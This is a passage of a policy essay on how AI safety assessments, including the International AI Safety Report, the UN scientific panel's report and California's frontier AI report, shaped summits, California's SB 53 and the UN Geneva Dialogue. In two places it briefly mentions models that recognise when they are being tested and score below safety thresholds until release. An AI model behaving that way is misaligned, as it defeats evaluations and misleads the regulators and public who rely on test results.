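Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, prefers liability to new rules. He told reporters that the first line of defence is "liability for your own actions", and suspects that AI companies want regulation partly to escape liability. His argument deserves more attention in debates about evidence, because a developer who expects to pay for any harm has a reason to investigate the danger, and holds test data that governments lack. In the example, a developer facing a bill of 10 would add a safeguard costing 1 once it estimated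 the chance of harm at more than 10%, without waiting for a regulator. But courts also need evidence of who caused what, and a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns, so liability is weakest for the harms that leave governments the least time to wait.

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should produce evidence as well as follow it, which could resolve part of the dispute. Governments could encourage companies to test models before release and disclose more about their safety practices. They could also monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers who examine AI systems in good faith.

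The invented example shows why this can be better than either acting or waiting. Suppose half of the harm would occur evenly over the first year, acting now costs 1, and waiting a year costs 1.2. If the government passes a reporting rule that costs 0.1, it learns the truth in six months instead of twelve. Only a quarter of the harm can occur before then, so the expected cost is 0.8, made up of 0.5 for that harm, 0.2 for the later rule and 0.1 for the reporting. The advantage disappears if the reports take a year to arrive, or if companies disclose only favorable information.

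Casper and Bommasani agree on much of this, and both helped write the 2026 Safety Report, as did Kapoor. Narayanan was a senior adviser. Researchers like them still disagree mainly about what governments should do about irreversible harms before better evidence arrives.

Governments can also decide in advance what evidence would make them act. Companies already do something similar in their safety frameworks, which describe the precautions they will take if a model reaches a certain level of ability. At least 12 companies had such a framework by late 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Agreeing on a threshold beforehand saves officials months of arguing about whether a result is alarming enough. But developers currently set the thresholds themselves and run most of the tests, and a model that can detect when it is being tested might score below the threshold until after its release.

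## How governments have used the AI assessments

Few governments have said in advance what evidence would make them act on AI, so researchers have to look in speeches, drafts and laws for signs that an assessment influenced them. These records are easy to misread because officials use research in several ways, as the sociologist Carol Weiss pointed out in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979). They may use a finding to make a decision that is still open. Research may also change how they understand a problem over the years, often without their remembering where an idea came from. Or they may cite research to justify what they have already decided.

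| Use of research | What would show it | What could be mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct use in a decision | A draft that changed after officials read a finding, with notes giving the finding as the reason | A final text that cites the assessment |
| Gradual change in understanding | New categories or questions in official papers, traceable to the assessment | The same ideas arriving through the news or other research |
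| Justification of an earlier decision | A policy older than the assessment, and later speeches that cite the assessment in its favour | A decision to keep the policy after an honest look at the evidence |

A citation is compatible with all three uses, so it shows only that someone, possibly only a speechwriter, knew of the assessment. Weiss did not consider justification improper, as long as nobody distorts the findings and all sides have access to them.

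### The Safety Report at the summits

Bengio's team has timed its reports for international summits. An interim version came out in May 2024, a few days before governments met in Seoul. The first full edition appeared less than two weeks before the Paris summit of February 2025, and the second came out in February 2026, the same month as the New Delhi summit. The timing gives the report an audience, but delegates have little chance to use it because officials usually negotiate summit texts for weeks beforehand.

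In Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, one of the most concrete results of any of these summits. The promise would probably have looked much the same without the interim report, although the report covers the same subject. The report came out only a few days before the summit, and companies take longer than that to agree to such a promise. Anthropic and OpenAI had also published frameworks of this kind in 2023, before the report existed.

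At the Paris summit, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety, and the United States and Britain both declined to sign the declaration. The British government, which had commissioned the Safety Report, complained among other things that the declaration did not deal adequately with national security. Its refusal to sign is not evidence that the report changed anyone's mind. The report might well lead a reader to make the same complaint, but Britain had been worried about AI and security since before the Bletchley summit.

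Official web pages are even weaker evidence of government use. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources presents the 2026 edition to the public and names the Australian on its advisory panel, Liming Zhu of the national science agency. The department adds its own conclusion that uncertainty about AI progress shows a need for developers, researchers and policymakers to adopt suitable risk management, but it does not connect this to any Australian decision.

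The Australian page also repeats the Safety Report's division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Use of a report's categories can be better evidence of influence than a citation, because officials who organise their work around them have probably read the report, or work by someone who had. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion that the Brookings Institution published without speakers' names. Participants said the three categories appear in Chinese AI law and are driving further work to track risks.

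If a comparison of the texts confirmed this, it would be a good example of a gradual change in understanding in the country with the most leading developers after the United States. But the summary neither names nor quotes the law, and Chinese officials could have chosen ordinary words like "misuse" and "malfunction" on their own.

Participants in the same discussion also thought that international forums were converging on a shared list of AI risks, partly because of the Safety Report and the UN Panel's report. They mentioned risks to jobs, biosecurity and personal autonomy, as well as deepfake harassment and cyberattacks. This is some of the most direct testimony so far that the reports have had influence, but it comes from people who follow such reports closely. Delegates could also have arrived at the same list through news coverage.

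In Europe, the ideas in the assessments may have reached policymakers more through the people who worked on them than through the documents. The European Union's 2025 code of practice gives developers of general-purpose AI one way to comply with the AI Act. Bengio chaired one of the expert groups that drafted it, and Daniel Privitera, a lead writer of the first Safety Report, was a vice-chair of that group. Both men would have known much the same things without the report, so its effect on the code is almost impossible to isolate.

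### From a review to a law in California

California provides the clearest example of a review of evidence leading to a law. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. He turned to a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) reviews existing evidence, including the history of tobacco and fossil fuel regulation. Unlike either international assessment, it also offers policy principles, though the experts did not argue for or against any particular bill.

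Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the vetoed bill, already had a narrower one before the legislature. Senate Bill 53 at first dealt mainly with whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster. In July 2025, weeks after the experts finished, he added requirements on safety plans and incident reporting, saying he was following their recommendations. Newsom signed the bill that September. In the bill's opening findings, legislators credit the experts with sound principles for AI policy.

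| Provision | Vetoed bill, 2024 | Experts' report, 2025 | Senate Bill 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers publish safety plans | Yes | In favour of more transparency | Yes |
| Developers report serious incidents | Yes | In favour | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | In favour | Yes |
| Duty of care to prevent catastrophes | Yes | Not proposed | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | Not proposed | No |
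| Independent audits | Yes | In favour of outside evaluation | No, but developers disclose their use of outside evaluators |

The first three provisions can't have originated with the experts, because all of them were in the vetoed bill. The main change was the removal of the duty of care and the shutdown requirement. The experts had not proposed removing either, but AI companies had fought both and Newsom had vetoed the bill that contained them, so Wiener could have known without a report that they would be difficult to pass.

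The case for direct use rests on July 2025, when Wiener changed his bill in the direction favoured by a recent report and gave the report as his reason. Nobody has produced a similar record for either international assessment. The events also fit the use of research as justification, because Newsom needed a reason to sign a relative of the bill he had rejected, and Wiener could now appeal to experts Newsom had chosen. Both descriptions are probably true. Legislators also used the advice selectively. The experts supported outside evaluation, but legislators removed an audit requirement from an earlier version of the new bill.

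The Safety Report may have contributed to the law indirectly. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise traced the law's incident reporting to both the California report and the Safety Report, and Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, has also written for the Safety Report. The law follows his advice that policy should produce evidence as well as be based on it, because the state will now learn of incidents that companies might otherwise have kept to themselves. New York and California have since coordinated on what counts as an AI incident.

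California's experts had two advantages over the international teams. The governor had asked for their advice and would have to sign or veto the next bill, and many leading AI developers are headquartered in the state.

### What governments said in Geneva

The UN Panel's report went to every government on 1 July 2026, five days before the Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva. Guterres had told the Panel's first meeting that its report would be "a reference point for that Dialogue", according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue, with more than 60 ministers.

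On the first morning, five of the 29 speakers for governments or groups of governments referred to the report, according to the session's unofficial machine transcript, United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. Kenya's minister thanked Guterres for convening the Panel but did not mention its findings. Speakers had only three to five minutes each, and some had probably written their speeches before 1 July, so those who did not mention the report did not necessarily ignore it.

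Luxembourg's prime minister called the report useful and mentioned the concern for children expressed in it. Algeria's minister took note of it "with appreciation", a diplomatic phrase that does not commit a government to anything. Lesotho's deputy prime minister concluded from it that the effects of AI will depend on governments' policy choices as well as on the technology.

Uruguay's representative made the most use of the report, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. She said its scientific evidence confirmed many concerns these countries had already raised, including that computing power, data and expertise belong to a few and that many countries that can use AI lack the capacity to govern it. She also said the findings "confirm" that AI governance must now focus on implementation, and she asked for finance, training and technology transfer.

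The Panel documents the concentration of AI resources, but no study can confirm what governance should focus on, because that is a political judgement. The bloc also held these positions before the Panel existed, so its use of the assessment is justification in Weiss's sense. The assessment could still matter in a negotiation, because a country asking for computing power has a stronger case when 40 experts from every region have described the shortage.

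Spain's minister cited the Panel's warnings, saying the science was a reminder of how little time governments had. He then turned directly to his own government's record, listing the EU's AI Act and Spain's AI supervisory agency, both of which are older than the Panel. His praise was not neutral, because Spain had helped to negotiate the Panel's creation and hosted it in Madrid.

A Saudi minister's speech shows that counting citations can miss possible influence. He said that two countries hold 90% of the world's computing power for AI. The Panel reports that the United States has 75% and China 15% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. The minister may have added the Panel's figures together and left out that they cover only those clusters, or he may have found the 90% figure elsewhere.

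China's minister praised open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen but did not mention the Panel. *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a commentary published the same day on the website of a centre at China's Fudan University, noted that the Panel's report describes both models as important. The minister could have cited the report to support his policy, and his omission suggests that he felt no need to.

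Guterres cited the science in warning delegates about the speed of AI, the concentration of power and the loss of shared truth. He then presented several proposals, including a global fund for AI and an initiative on environmental disclosure. Neither idea can have come from the Panel's published report, although the report may help him win support for them. He had launched the environmental initiative two weeks earlier, before the report came out, and his advisory body had recommended a global fund in 2024. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described the report's contents as "independently verified" in a press release from the United Nations (2026), which overstates how much outside checking the report had received.

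According to Tanner and colleagues, the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the Panel's work. Some members were less careful on stage. Bengio reminded delegates that the report makes no specific recommendations, then gave his own opinion that the world was on a "seriously dangerous" path. Another member said the most urgent need was for rapid, coordinated international standards. Delegates could not easily tell which of these statements all 40 experts had approved. The Indian Express could also have misled readers by reporting that the Panel's document "calls for policies" to promote competition and wider access to computing power.

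### After Geneva

The Dialogue ended with a summary by its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, which they published in September. They observed "emerging convergence" in four areas, according to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI could do much for development if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access
- countries remain divided by infrastructure, computing power, data and skills, and need investment and cooperation
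- developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system
- no government, company or institution can govern AI alone

Governments had already taken this position on capacity before they read the Panel's report, though it closely resembles the Panel's finding that access to AI does not guarantee benefits. The UN began consulting governments and others in January, two months before the Panel first met, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026).

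Bengio told the delegates that there are no known technical guarantees that AI systems will follow instructions, and that models are harder to evaluate because they can recognise tests. Neither warning appears among the four areas, apart from the general remark about risks. Governments seem to have taken up the findings that matched their priorities and left the others. Several participants in the Brookings discussion were more positive, and thought the report had given the UN a diagnosis that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building. Both views can be right if the report has so far influenced UN officials more than the governments they serve.

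No known resolution from the General Assembly's September session relies on the Panel's findings. Participants in the Brookings discussion had expected little from the session unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving open-weight models.

A better test of the Panel's influence will come in 2027. On 16 October 2026, the General Assembly's president appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to chair the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The chairs must also hold talks for governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance, which will feed into a wider review of digital cooperation in September 2027. Joris de Mooij proposes in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) that the chairs use the Panel's work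 to guide these talks. He also quotes the previous chairs, who admitted that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

Governments will have to negotiate this text, so researchers may be able to compare drafts from before and after the Panel's full report in 2027. If delegates added a passage on testing frontier models only after that report, and said the report was their reason, that would be evidence that they used it directly. The Panel's members serve for three years, but it may not have this audience for long, because the General Assembly has so far asked the Dialogue to meet only once more.

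### The American refusal

The United States opposed the UN Panel before the Panel had published any findings. When the General Assembly voted on its members in February 2026, the American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). She said that the UN should not dictate AI governance, and that it should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid and stop trying to regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

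The US government had already taken this position in September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

The Panel can't regulate anything, so Lovelace's objection doesn't apply to it if taken literally. The objection makes more sense as a worry about what the Panel's work could lead to. In a speech in Geneva, Guterres cited the Panel's warnings and asked for common safety baselines for frontier systems. A government that doesn't want such rules has reason to be wary of a scientific body that others will cite in favour of them. But this is a less convincing reason to oppose the assessment itself, because governments can accept a finding and still reject a rule based on it.

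We can infer little from the vote about what American officials think of the science, because they had none to judge in February. Two American scientists, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the Panel despite their government's opposition. The United States also took part in Geneva, though at a low level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. The American government accepts international cooperation on AI outside the UN. In June, at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains, 34 other countries joined the United States in a statement on the opportunities of AI.

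The American government also depends less on published assessments than other governments do. One of its centres has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can also choose to give the government up to 30 days of access to new models before release, although Tanner and colleagues note that the order doesn't mention testing. American officials can therefore learn about a model before the UN Panel has any material on it to review.

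### Who can use the findings

Few other governments have such access. Maria Ressa, the Panel's other co-chair, told the ministers in Geneva that most of their countries could not yet test these systems, audit them or govern them on their own terms. Fudan University's commentary argues that a shared assessment partly makes up for this, because countries short of computing power, data and evaluators can at least join the discussion with the same evidence as everyone else. According to UN figures it cites, 118 countries have taken no part in any influential international process on AI governance.

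The argument holds for findings that an official can apply without testing a model. The Panel describes how AI helped screen 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The programme worked because an existing health network could treat the people it identified. A health minister in any country can apply this finding by asking, before buying a screening system, whether her clinics could treat the patients it finds.

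Other findings are harder to apply. Suppose a company offers a hospital in Lesotho a chatbot to advise patients. The Panel's report says that AI often performs badly in languages with little training data, but it can't show whether this product gives safe answers in Sesotho. To find out, the hospital's director needs bilingual nurses to ask the chatbot typical patients' questions and doctors to check the answers. This takes time and some training but little computing power, so modest help could make this part of the assessment much more useful.

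Outsiders need expert staff and the developer's cooperation to test frontier models for dangerous abilities before release. Cambodia's minister asked other countries to help train regulators and share information about incidents. Zambia, speaking for a group of countries that promotes AI capacity-building, asked governments to share risk assessment tools and safety test results. Sharing results would cost far less than building a testing institute in every country, but the companies that hold most of the results would have to release them.

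Governments are being offered more help, but much of it does not train people to evaluate AI. UNESCO says over 50,000 civil servants and judicial staff have benefited from its training and tools. Kenya plans to put 20,000 public officers through a course on AI in government by 2027. Officials who presented a new directory of the UN's AI work in Geneva counted 508 AI tools and 498 research products but only 152 training items, according to the machine transcript of the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Only 87 of 623 initiatives involved more than one UN body, so several agencies may be offering the same ministry similar help.

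Even well-trained evaluators in Lesotho would have no authority over a developer in California. Most of the governments that praised the Panel's report in Geneva can't make a frontier developer disclose a test result, and the government best placed to do so voted against the Panel. Smaller countries have some power as customers. Neighbouring health ministries could together refuse to buy any system that had not passed a test in their own languages, and cite the Panel's evidence to explain why.
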